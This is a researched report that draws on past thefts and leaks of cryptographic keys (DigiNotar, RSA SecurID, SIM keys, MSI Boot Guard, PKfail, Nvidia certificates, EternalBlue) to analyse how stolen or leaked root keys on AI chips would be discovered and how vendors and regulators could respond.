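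They had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites and did not appear in the issuing system's records. From 4 August, somebody used it on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably fed false entries to the servers that translate website names into internet addresses, so that people who typed Google's address reached a fake site. Most browsers connected because the certificate had a valid signature from a trusted authority. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, which only roughly indicates the number of people affected. About 95% of the browsers' requests to check the certificate came from Iran.

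Google's browser, Chrome, also checked the certificate against a built-in list of the authorities that should vouch for Google's sites, a technique called certificate pinning. DigiNotar was not on the list, so Chrome blocked the page even though the signature was valid. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a Google support forum, and others soon reported the same thing. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

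Chrome's pin worked because it did not depend on the signature being genuine. A verifier could similarly record each AI chip's identity key at purchase and reject any other key presented for that chip, even one with a valid certificate. This would protect only chips whose keys the verifier had recorded in advance, and Chrome's pin had a similar limit.

DigiNotar's server had been receiving evidence of the attack for a month. Before trusting a certificate, many browsers send its serial number to the issuer to check whether it has been revoked. DigiNotar's server replied "good" 654,313 times about the fraudulent Google certificate. The standard at the time called for that reply unless the number was on the list of revoked certificates, and nobody was checking for numbers DigiNotar had no record of issuing. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began rejecting every serial number missing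 from its records.

The investigators could not reconstruct everything the intruder had signed. DigiNotar kept its signing logs on the servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so an absence of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse. The investigators could rule it out for only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, which issued certificates for card payments in shops. Activating that authority's key required a smartcard, which had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the break-in.

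The Dutch government took operational control of DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers withdrew their trust if they had not already done so. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the forum post.

### RSA's SecurID secrets

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a number that changes about every minute. An employee types in the number when logging in to a company network. The token calculates the number from a secret stored inside it, and the login server does the same calculation with its own copy of the secret. Anyone who steals the secrets can calculate the numbers too, though an attacker may still need to learn an employee's password and which token the employee has.

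RSA detected the intrusion itself and announced it in March 2011, but said little about what the intruders had taken. Mohan (2011) noted in *RSA Breach Notification* on 18 March that the only information available was an open letter alluding to data about SecurID. According to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, RSA also said it was "confident" that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on its SecurID customers.

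In May, somebody attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. According to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used information from the March theft. RSA's customers had therefore known about the theft for 11 weeks without knowing how serious it was. The stolen secrets remained usable after the announcement because they were inside devices that employees were still carrying.

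It is unclear how widely the thieves used the secrets. Lockheed was the only confirmed case, according to SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*. Lockheed said it had thwarted the attack, though some security experts doubted that it had disclosed everything. Executives at L-3, another defence contractor, said attackers had used cloned tokens against their company too. RSA was still investigating that claim when eWeek published *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011).

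On 6 June, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, offered to replace tokens for customers concerned with protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the offer extended to virtually every customer. Lockheed banned remote access to its network for a week and changed every employee's token, according to Softpedia's *RSA Offers to Replace All SecurID Tokens Following Lockheed Martin Attack*. Coviello also wrote that the attack did not reflect a new vulnerability in SecurID, according to Information Age's *RSA confirms stolen tokens’ role in Lockheed hack* (2011). This may have been true of the design, but the design did not protect customers whose secrets had been stolen.

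The Cyber Safety Review Board says industry researchers link the theft to Storm-0558. Google's threat analysts connected at least one entity tied to that group with the attackers behind the RSA theft. If they are right, the same group was responsible for two of these four cases, 12 years apart. The cases would then be weaker evidence of how key thieves generally behave than four unrelated thefts would be.

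### The SIM card keys

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company has a copy. The phone and the network use it to recognise each other and encrypt calls. Phone companies usually buy SIM cards with the keys already loaded, so the manufacturer has to send them a file listing the keys. Anyone who intercepts that file can get thousands of keys at once.

The Intercept (2015) published secret documents from Edward Snowden that describe how the British agency GCHQ, with support from the US National Security Agency, collected these files. Analysts searched the email of employees of phone companies and SIM manufacturers, looking for technical terms used in key transfers. Some companies sent the files with weak encryption or none. In a two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ obtained 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses.

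The documents also describe an operation against Gemalto, the world's largest SIM manufacturer. In one slide, GCHQ claimed that it had planted malware on several of the company's computers and believed it had the "entire network". These are the thieves' own accounts, so the evidence about who was responsible is stronger than in the other three cases, though the thieves may have exaggerated their success.

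An agency with the keys could record encrypted calls over the air and decrypt them later, including calls it had recorded before it got the keys. It did not need to send anything to the phone company, so it left no trace on the network. Gemalto knew nothing of the operation until reporters called in February 2015, about five years after the thefts began. Its security team investigated and at first found no sign of a break-in.

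Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. The company had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010. In June, someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, someone sent a customer emails that contained malware and appeared to come from Gemalto. The company stopped both attacks but did not learn who was responsible. Gemalto says the attackers reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys. It also says it had already adopted a secure system for sending keys to customers, with rare exceptions.

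Gemalto has a good case that it was not the source of many of the keys. The Intercept says the agencies collected millions of keys during three months of 2010, but the individual thefts it describes add up to about 393,000. Of those, 300,000 came from Somalia, and Gemalto says it never supplied the Somali phone company in the documents. Both accounts say the method failed against networks in Pakistan, and Gemalto says it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani companies at the time.

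Gemalto's claim that few keys leaked through its own transfers is harder to check. Gemalto could not tell from its internal records whether someone had copied a file on its way to a phone company or from an employee's personal email. Gemalto also says stolen keys would not allow spying on newer 3G and 4G networks because the thief could not connect to them, but someone who only listens does not need to connect. The cryptographer Matthew Green told The Intercept that keys would be essential for spying on those networks, though the custom algorithms some phone companies use might create a further obstacle.

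Gemalto recommended encrypting keys in storage and transit, using newer SIM cards and giving each phone company its own algorithms, but it did not announce a recall. It also said that most older cards in the affected countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. The agencies would therefore have had to keep stealing new keys, unlike someone who stole the root key for a generation of AI chips.

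### What exposed each theft

| | Microsoft | DigiNotar | RSA | SIM keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief obtained | A signing key | Use of signing keys | Secrets for login tokens | Individual SIM keys, number disputed |
| Likely thief | Storm-0558, a group tied to China | Someone in Iran | Possibly Storm-0558 | GCHQ and the NSA |
| Main evidence | Servers the group used | Internet addresses and a repeated phrase | Google's later analysis | The agencies' own documents |
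| Time before discovery | One month to seven years | 9 days for the first certificates, 49 for Google's | Not public | About five years |
| What exposed it | A customer's mail log | A check of the owner's records, then Chrome | RSA's detection of the intrusion | A leak of secret documents |
| Known use | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | About 298,000 internet addresses | One confirmed attack | Keys collected in bulk, extent of spying unknown |
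| Owner's response | Revoked the key | Revoked certificates in stages, then went bankrupt | Offered new tokens after 11 weeks | Disputed the scale |

RSA and DigiNotar each detected something while the theft was under way. DigiNotar could do so because the intruder was signing with the company's own equipment. Gemalto also noticed attacks at about the time of the theft, but did not connect them to stolen keys until it read the leaked documents. A vendor that stops an intrusion may therefore still not know whether the intruder took its root key.

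The Microsoft theft and the fraudulent Google certificate were discovered when attackers used the stolen key and the certificate against watchful targets. An attack on a watchful target also showed RSA's customers that the company had been too confident in March. Detection depended on whether someone had a clear idea of what normal use looked like. The Google certificate was used in hundreds of thousands of connections in Iran before Chrome users reported the browser's warnings. In the Microsoft case, one of the 22 affected organisations raised the alarm.

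The SIM key operation became public because Snowden leaked the agencies' documents, not through either kind of detection. The agencies had listened to calls without sending forged messages.

### Why a careful thief could last longer

The table includes only thefts that were discovered, so these cases probably understate how long a careful thief can keep a key. Suppose states steal 20 keys. They use ten carelessly, and all ten thefts become public within five years. They use the other ten quietly, and each of those thefts has a 5% chance of discovery per year. After five years, the public would know of about 12 thefts, ten of them careless, and might conclude that key thieves usually get caught quickly, even though about eight of the 20 thefts would still be secret.

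The SIM case, which is in the table only because of Snowden's leaks, gives some reason to think that undiscovered thefts exist. Schneier argues in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys* that the agencies are extremely unlikely to have attacked only one manufacturer. The Intercept found evidence for this in a 2011 document describing GCHQ's preparations for similar operations against Giesecke & Devrient, a German competitor.

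Even after a key theft is discovered, some uses of the key may remain unknown. DigiNotar's server also received 545 requests about eight other serial numbers that investigators could not match to any certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues say these requests may have come from small attacks or the intruder's own tests. The attack that someone noticed, which targeted Google users, produced more than a thousand times as many requests.

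The other difficulty is that three of these thieves used what they stole against systems that belonged to someone else, which gave each victim a chance to notice. Storm-0558 had to present its tokens to Microsoft's servers. US government investigators reproduced the rest of its method and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating entries in the mail log. The victims' browsers had to accept the fraudulent Google certificate, and the attackers at Lockheed had to get past the company's login system.

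These cases are useful precedents for a thief who sends forged attestations to a verifier or installs malicious firmware on a rival's chips, but poor ones for a state that uses a stolen firmware or licence key on chips in its own data centre. There, no victim is watching and a protocol among outsiders cannot soundly detect the theft. The SIM operation is the closest match, because the agencies could use the keys on their own equipment. It stayed secret for about five years, roughly as long as Petrie expects an AI chip to last.

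## Keys and exploits that became public

Hardware makers have lost control of signing keys several times since 2022, and some of those keys work much like an AI chip's root key. Anyone can compare a key with the firmware that companies offer for download once the key is public, but not while a thief keeps it secret. Researchers have used this comparison to count the products that trust a published key.

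### Boot Guard keys that nobody can replace

In March 2023, an extortion gang called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards. According to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*, the gang claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of files, demanded $4 million and later began publishing the files. They contained private keys for Intel's Boot Guard.

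*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware research company Binarly, explains what these keys control. The chipset's fuses hold a hash of the PC maker's public key. At power-on, the machine uses that hash to check a small signed file called the Key Manifest, which holds the hash of a second public key. That second key checks another signed file, the Boot Policy Manifest, which holds the hash of the first block of firmware. Someone with the private keys can alter the first block and sign new files to match, and the machine will start normally.

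In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) counted four leaked Boot Guard keys affecting 116 MSI devices. They also found 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products, and an Intel key that 14 devices from several manufacturers trust. The Intel key can also unlock debugging features, although Binarly thought it might be left over from development and that finished products should reject it.

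The facts were still unsettled immediately after publication. On 8 May 2023, Intel said only that it was investigating researchers' claims, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023).

Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in it. Neither that analysis nor the 2025 follow-up reports an attack using the leaked Boot Guard keys. An attacker would have to get altered firmware onto a victim's machine, and Schneier (2023), in *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen*, notes that delivering a signed payload is not easy. But few people would notice a successful attack, because most security software cannot inspect firmware.

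Revocation cannot help the affected machines because the Boot Guard key hash fused into them cannot be changed. MSI therefore has to sign genuine updates for those machines with keys that outsiders also have. Matrosov and Pagani found that companies were still releasing firmware signed with leaked Boot Guard keys in 2025.

The MSI leak was one of at least three such leaks. In autumn 2022, somebody posted 6 gigabytes of firmware files on GitHub. The files included five Boot Guard keys that affect 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Matrosov and Pagani say it remains unclear whether the leak was malicious or accidental. In March 2025, a researcher told Binarly that the laptop maker Clevo had included Boot Guard keys in a firmware update package. Binarly found two unencrypted private keys in the package, which could be obtained without a break-in. It also found 15 firmware images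 for Gigabyte devices that relied on those keys.

In both of those cases, a key from one company's files worked on another company's machines. A chip vendor that follows Petrie's advice to use separate keys for separate batches would also have to make sure its suppliers and partners do not quietly share them. More keys are also harder to track. Matrosov and Pagani found 178 different Secure Boot master keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2025 and only three in HP's. One leaked HP key could affect far more of the company's machines, but HP has fewer keys to guard.

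### A test key marked "DO NOT TRUST"

Those master keys, called Platform Keys, belong to UEFI Secure Boot, a standard PC system that checks software loaded after the firmware. Whoever holds the private half of a machine's Platform Key can change which other keys the machine accepts. Unlike a Boot Guard hash, the Platform Key is stored where an update can rewrite it.

AMI, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, gave its customers test keys for development. The keys' names included "DO NOT TRUST", but manufacturers shipped them anyway. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* explains that nothing in the software checked for such labels. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024), named after the flaw, reports 813 affected products.

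Most of these test keys have not leaked, as far as anyone knows, but one private key appeared on GitHub in January 2023 and stayed there for about six months, until AMI had the files taken down. Manufacturers still kept releasing firmware that trusted the key until June 2024. Matrosov and Pagani's product list suggests that the key reached 364 products, from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Binarly found the key while adding a feature to its scanning tool, told CERT/CC in April 2024 and announced the problem that July.

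The key was public for about 18 months before most people who relied on it had any warning. A leak alerts defenders only if somebody recognises the key and works out which products use it. Removing the file from GitHub achieved neither, and the number of affected devices kept rising until Binarly's announcement.

After the announcement, the number fell sharply, and Matrosov and Pagani found almost no vulnerable firmware among the 2025 releases they examined. Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test key on existing machines. The fall shows that manufacturers stopped making the mistake, but it does not measure how many owners repaired the machines they already had. CERT/CC's note describes what an attacker could do with the key but reports no actual attack.

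The server maker Supermicro has been less willing to change. Its servers have a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. Binarly found that on some models, the controller's start-up code was signed with another key marked "DO NOT TRUST". The matching public key may be in memory that can be written only once. Supermicro replied that the private key had not leaked and that it protects the key as carefully as its production keys. When Matrosov and Pagani checked again in 2025, the latest firmware still used the key.

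AMD made a related mistake by using a key that was public from the start. In 2025, Google researchers reported that AMD processors from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4 relied on an example key printed in an American technical standard. With it, the researchers could forge updates to microcode, which controls how a processor carries out each instruction. They could make the instruction for generating random numbers return 4 every time. AMD issued updates to fix the flaw, so it could largely repair this failure too.

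### Nvidia's certificates and the malware that followed

Nvidia has already had signing keys leak, though not the ones that protect its chips. In February 2022, the Lapsus$ gang stole about a terabyte of the company's data, as Threatpost (2022) reports. The gang demanded money and that Nvidia make its drivers open source. The files it released included two certificates and private keys for signing Windows software.

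Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applied stricter rules only to certificates issued after 29 July 2015.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the researcher Florian Roth found malware signed with the leaked certificate within hours of another researcher's public warning. By 5 March, ten days after the attack on Nvidia, Roth was sharing searches that would find more. The malware included tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely.

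Roth's detection rule looks for programs that carry one of the leaked certificates and whose own date stamp is later than 1 March 2022. Nvidia had no reason to sign anything new with certificates that had expired years earlier, so any match is suspicious. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware, lists 45 matches, the first on 7 March 2022 and the latest on 19 March 2026. Attackers have probably signed many more files that nobody submitted to the database.

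Microsoft initially advised administrators to write rules controlling which Nvidia drivers their computers could load. A security engineer told Threatpost that this was impractical for most Windows users. The certificate later went onto a revocation list, but a driver signed with it still turned up that September. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) links the driver to attackers who used Cuba ransomware and wanted to switch off security software before locking a victim's files.

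Windows should reject a driver with a revoked certificate, so the September driver may not have worked on up-to-date machines. But the attackers also had other versions of the same driver. Some carried certificates from Chinese companies, and some carried a valid signature from Microsoft. Revoking Nvidia's certificate did not block these versions.

| Leak | Products that trusted the keys | First recorded misuse | What the owner could do |
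|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia certificates, February 2022 | Windows PCs in general | Within ten days | Revoke them, though machines had to receive the change |
| Lenovo firmware files, autumn 2022 | 47 | None reported by Binarly | Change keys only in new machines |
| AMI test key, January 2023 | About 364 | None reported by Binarly | Replace the key with an update |
| MSI Boot Guard keys, 2023 | 116 | None reported by Binarly | Change keys only in new machines |
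| Clevo Boot Guard keys, 2025 | 15 firmware images found | None reported by Binarly | Change keys only in new machines |

Attackers misused the replaceable Nvidia certificates but not, as far as anyone has reported, the permanent Boot Guard keys, probably because the certificates were easier to use. A criminal could attach an Nvidia signature to existing malware and send it to any Windows PC. Using a Boot Guard key means modifying firmware for a particular model of PC and then installing it, and criminals have easier ways to break in.

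### How often revocation works

The Nvidia case is one of thousands in which somebody signed malware with a certificate that Windows trusted. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras measured how these certificates were abused and how the issuing authorities responded.

"Certified Malware" started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers. It kept the signed files that at least 20 antivirus products classified as malicious, excluding adware and similar nuisances. Of the 325 files left, 136 had malformed signatures, often copied from another program. The other 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

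To identify stolen certificates, Kim and colleagues checked whether each one had also signed harmless software. The real owner of a stolen certificate would have used it to sign such software, while a criminal who obtained a certificate by fraud would have had little reason to. They concluded that 72 of the 111 certificates were probably stolen. They contacted 23 of the owners, and five of the eight who replied had not known about the abuse.

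The authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, including four of the five issued to shell companies but about 15% of the stolen ones. A plausible explanation is that revoking a stolen certificate can also break its owner's genuine software, a risk that doesn't arise with a shell company. Kim and colleagues estimated that about 80% of abused certificates would still be unrevoked more than five and a half years after they were first used to sign malware.

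A follow-up, *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018), measured the delay more precisely. The study checked 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded when each new certificate appeared. For the 254 certificates that had signed malware and whose dates could be compared, revocation came an average of 171 days after antivirus companies first saw the malware. The median was 38 days; a minority of very slow cases, the worst lasting more than four years, raised the average. These figures exclude certificates that nobody revoked, so they make the system look faster than it is.

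The follow-up also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had noticed, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one antivirus database contains 100 abused certificates, another contains 80, and 20 are in both. The first database contains a quarter of the certificates in the second. If it also contains a quarter of all abused certificates, the total is 400, although the two databases together contain only 160. With the real data, the estimated total averaged 2.74 times the number observed. This is probably an underestimate, because security companies share samples, which makes the overlap larger than chance would.

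Signed malware can keep working after its certificate is revoked. A signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires, so that old software keeps running. When an authority revokes the certificate, it picks a date, and signatures from before that date remain valid. Genuine programs fail if the date is too early, and some of the malware survives if it is too late. Kim and colleagues found at least 45 certificates whose dates were too late, leaving at least 250 malicious files with valid signatures.

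A verifier that learns of a stolen attestation key would face the same choice about old reports. The authorities had samples of the malware, which gave them a latest possible date for the theft, but the owner of a silently stolen root key might have no such evidence until somebody published the key.

A revocation also has to reach the computers that rely on it. Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that were never reachable during the study, and Windows normally runs a program if it cannot check whether the program's certificate has been revoked. Official lists can also differ. Matrosov and Pagani describe a 2024 case in which Microsoft blocked some unsafe start-up software but the industry's shared list omitted it for about six months, so machines relying on that list kept accepting it.

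Revocation has not improved much since. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection of 3.2 million signed malicious files. Public authorities had revoked 2,072 of the 11,797 certificates they had issued that were used to sign malware, or about 18%. The samples differ too much to show that revocation has become worse, but in each of them most abused certificates stayed valid.

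Zhao and colleagues also found a problem that chip vendors could easily repeat. A revocation list must itself be signed, and Windows requires the signature to come from the certificate that issued the abused one. If the issuing certificate has expired, the authority may have destroyed that certificate's private key, as some rules require. The authority then cannot revoke any certificate issued with that key. Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for this problem. A chip vendor that destroys an old key for safety should first check that it will never need that key to sign a revocation list.

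These certificates are also an easier case than a root key. Each belonged to one software company, and an authority above that company could cancel it, but a chip's root key has no authority above it.

### One agency, then two, then everyone

The closest thing to an experiment on the effects of publication involves software flaws rather than keys. The NSA hacking tool EternalBlue was one of several that exploited flaws in Windows file sharing. At first only the NSA had these tools, then a rival used some of them, and later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the collection.

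| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before March 2016 | The NSA has the tools; it has not said when it began using them |
| 31 March 2016 | Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, uses related tools in Hong Kong and, an hour later, in Belgium |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers release samples and offer the rest to the highest bidder |
| March 2017 | Microsoft fixes the flaws behind EternalBlue and related tools |
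| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue and other tools |
| May 2017 | The WannaCry ransomware uses EternalBlue to spread around the world |
| May 2019 | Symantec reveals Buckeye's earlier use |

Most of these dates come from Symantec's *Buckeye*. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* adds that researchers have linked the Buckeye group to China's Ministry of State Security. The group used a version of DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same collection as EternalBlue, but did not use EternalBlue itself. It installed the backdoor through a flaw that two tools related to EternalBlue also exploited.

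Microsoft released its fix a month before the tools were published. The timing fits press reports that the NSA had warned the company, though the NSA has not published what it said or when. If the reports are right, the agency gave up a valuable secret once it expected to lose exclusive use of it, which is roughly the best strategy under the timing models. It may not have known that it had already lost exclusive use to Buckeye.

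The attacks were narrowly targeted while only the two groups had the tools. Symantec lists Buckeye's targets before the leak as one in Belgium and others in Hong Kong, and thinks the aim was to steal information. After the leak, many attackers rushed to use the tools, and within days WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers that lacked an update released two months earlier. Publication gave the flaw to attackers who did not mind being noticed, though it did not make the flaw more powerful.

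Buckeye's version of the tool remained in use until at least September 2018, well after Microsoft had fixed the main flaw, and Symantec found a copy apparently built in March 2019. The Shadow Brokers may have accidentally helped to expose Buckeye when they published DoublePulsar, because investigators could then compare Buckeye's version with it.

How Buckeye got the tools is unknown. Symantec thinks the group may have captured them from network traffic during an NSA attack and rebuilt them. It considers a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider less likely. According to a press release published by Scoop, *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, this was the first time Symantec had seen a group recover such tools from an attack and reuse them. In a possible parallel, Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* reports strong evidence that a second Chinese group,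 APT31, had the actual files for another NSA exploit.

A victim who notices an exploit running on their computer can copy it, but cannot recover a private signing key from a forged signature. A state could therefore use a stolen root key for years without revealing it to its targets. A rival that captured a malicious firmware file signed with the key could install it on other chips of the same model, unless the signature covered the identity of a single chip, but could not sign a modified version.

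### What happens after a secret flaw is disclosed

EternalBlue is one case, and WannaCry made it an extreme one. Bilge and Dumitras looked for a general pattern in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using records of when harmless and malicious files first appeared on 11 million real computers. They searched for malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws but had appeared before those flaws were disclosed.

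"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, a figure Axelrod and Iliev later used, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months, according to eWeek. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

This is the largest increase in the study, not a typical one. Like the list of recorded key thefts, the sample leaves out secrets that never came to light, so the true average is probably longer than 312 days. A count of attacks also does not measure damage, because some targets have installed the fix after disclosure, and 1,000 clumsy attempts on ordinary PCs may do less harm than one successful attack on a ministry.

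### From PCs to AI chips

An increase of 100,000 times is possible for a Windows flaw because hundreds of millions of people own PCs and anyone can attack them over the internet. Few organisations own data-centre chips. Suppose that one state has secretly been using a stolen licence key, and that 300 smugglers and companies would also run unlicensed chips given the key. Publishing it would multiply the number of users by about 300. The number of unlicensed chips in use would grow by less if the state owned more chips than a typical smuggler or company. The tenfold increase in the earlier chip-day example is modest but not unreasonable.

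The limit on ownership does not protect honest owners from sabotage, because a saboteur needs access to the owners' servers but does not need to own any chips. The PC record is more reassuring about sabotage, since published accounts of the Boot Guard leaks describe no attacks. But a data centre full of AI chips is worth much more effort to an attacker than a gaming laptop, and ransomware gangs' use of the leaked Nvidia certificates shows that they will use a leaked key when it suits their existing methods.

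The lack of reported Boot Guard attacks is much less reassuring about smugglers, who already have the chips and do not need to break in anywhere. A smuggler with a firmware key would still need firmware that ignores the rules and runs the chip properly. The gangs that attacked MSI and Nvidia took source code as well as keys, which suggests that a future leak might include much of the code for such firmware. Using a leaked licence key would take less engineering, since someone could write a small program that signs licences and post it with the key.

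The other large difference is whether updates can end the danger. EternalBlue became less useful as computers received Microsoft's update, though many owners were slow to install it. The PKfail test key can also become less useful as devices are updated. Updates can't replace a fused key with no spare, and the vendor may have to keep using that key for its own updates, as MSI does. Even the slow revocations in Kim and colleagues' studies would be an improvement, because an authority was at least able to make them.

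## How the response should differ

When a root key has been published, its owner knows it is compromised and has to act faster than the people who downloaded it. An owner who only suspects a silent theft may be wrong. If the suspicion is right, the thief may also be reading the investigators' email.

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, says to stop signing with any compromised key and revoke it. This is good advice after a public leak, but less helpful when the owner only suspects a compromise or cannot replace the key. NIST also recommends writing a recovery plan in advance that lists every key and the people to notify, and includes a way to work out which signatures may be invalid. This plan would save time after either a silent theft or a public leak.

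### After a public leak

The owner should take these steps, overlapping them where possible:

1. Confirm that the key is genuine. The vendor calculates the public key from the leaked private key and compares it with the value fused into its chips, which takes minutes. It should check every product line, since companies sometimes share keys without realising it.
2. Stop verifiers trusting the key. Server operators can do this within hours, although genuine chips will then fail attestation until the vendor certifies them again.
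3. Move chips to a spare key where one exists. Attackers can use the leaked key to sign a fake emergency update, so owners should accept only an update signed with the spare.
4. Protect chips against hostile firmware. Until the update is in place, owners should restrict who can install firmware and disconnect the servers' management controllers from the internet. Chips with no spare key will need this protection permanently.
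5. Announce the leak, the affected products and the hashes of all genuine releases. The first warning should go out as soon as the vendor has confirmed the key, even if the update is not ready. Attackers already have the key, so silence would protect only the vendor's reputation.
6. Treat unreachable chips as ungoverned. If a million chips trust the key and owners can show that 920,000 have moved to the spare, the regulator should assume that the other 80,000 will run whatever their owners like. It would have to govern those chips by other means, such as inspections and electricity meters.

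Regulators can encourage chip owners to update. For firmware that adds licensing to existing chips, Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip purchases. The same incentives could persuade owners to install a replacement key, but not smugglers, who have no warranty and do not apply for approval.

If the chips have no spare key, the vendor cannot follow NIST's rule without giving up firmware updates. The practical choice is to keep signing with the leaked key, as MSI does, and give owners another way to recognise genuine releases, such as a transparency log.

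A leak also casts doubt on old attestation reports. NIST says a signed message may keep some value if other evidence shows it existed before the compromise, but people may suspect the recipient of altering it with the leaked key. A regulator could answer that suspicion if it had put hashes of its reports in a public log before the leak.

### After a suspected silent theft

The steps are different when the owner has only a suspicion:

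1. Preserve the evidence. Investigators copy the signing facility's logs and quietly extend the period for which other systems keep theirs.
2. Investigate on separate systems. The team uses new computers and accounts that have never touched the company network, and discusses the case in person.
3. Plant tests that only a thief would trigger.
4. Limit who knows.
5. Choose between rotating openly, rotating under cover of routine maintenance, and watching.

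Secrecy matters because an intruder who learns of the investigation can change methods and go undetected again, as *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) points out. Secrecy is harder to keep as more people know about the investigation. If each of 20 people has a 2% chance of letting something slip in a month, the chance that at least one does is about 33%.

The vendor could test for theft by leaving a decoy signing key among its encrypted backups and having verifiers quietly report any signature made with it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use that key, so a single signature would be strong evidence of theft. However, the decoy would not catch a thief who copied the real key earlier and no longer had access to the backups.

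The vendor could also certify all new chips with a different attestation key. Any certificate newly issued under the suspect key would then have to be a forgery. The vendor could leave the suspect key valid in the meantime, so that rejected reports don't alert the thief.

Verifiers may want more evidence from suspicious chips without alerting the chips' owners. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) suggests that customers auditing a cloud provider should make their audit requests look like ordinary ones. A verifier could similarly hide extra attestation requests among its daily checks.

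None of these tests can prove that the key has not been stolen. A thief who uses it only in a sealed data centre would trigger none of them, so the owner may have to choose a response without knowing whether a theft has occurred.

Open rotation is the fastest choice, because owners know the update is urgent. But the thief also learns that time is short, and a state could then use a key it had been saving for a crisis. After a silent theft, the vendor should therefore finish and test the update before it announces anything. After a public leak, it should warn people first.

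Covert rotation means including the new key in a scheduled release. This hides the reason for the change, but anyone who examines the release can see that it blows the old key's fuse. Owners will also install it more slowly. Watching saves the spare key and might identify the thief, but any harm continues in the meantime.

### How much suspicion is enough

Let C be the cost of rotating the key, H the harm that rotation would prevent if the theft were real, and p the probability that it is real. The owner should rotate when:

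p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Suppose rotation costs $50 million, and an undetected thief would cause $1 million of harm a day for 400 days. If rotation would prevent all of that harm, H is $400 million, and the owner should rotate once p exceeds 50/400, or 12.5%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that an owner may need to rotate the key even when it probably was not stolen.

H includes only the harm that rotation would prevent. A thief who runs forged firmware on its own chips can refuse the update, so rotating the firmware key might prevent very little. If it prevented a tenth of the harm, H would be $40 million, and rotation would not be worth $50 million even if the owner were certain of the theft. The case for rotation is stronger when the thief is attacking other people's chips or sending forged reports to a verifier.

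The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Customers, the regulator and the public may bear most of the $400 million. A vendor that would bear only $60 million would not want to rotate the key until p reached 83%. A regulator that wants the lower threshold may have to impose it or help pay for the rotation.

The last spare slot is worth saving for a later emergency. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the key in use will leak publicly during the chips' remaining life, and that such a leak would do $500 million more harm if no spare remained. Using the last slot now would then add an expected cost of 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million, to the $50 million cost of the rotation itself. This raises the threshold for rotating to 150/400, or 37.5%.

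The threshold rises further if the thief might also have taken the spare key. If there is a 30% chance of that, rotation prevents only 70% of the expected harm, or $280 million, and the threshold is about 54%.

The same evidence can therefore justify rotation for one chip and not for another. If the owner initially puts the chance of theft at 2%, and then finds something ten times as likely after a theft as without one, the probability rises to about 17%. That is enough to justify rotation if the chip has plenty of spare slots, but not if it has only one. Another independent finding, five times as likely after a theft as without one, would raise the probability to about 50%, above the 37.5% threshold for the chip with one spare slot.

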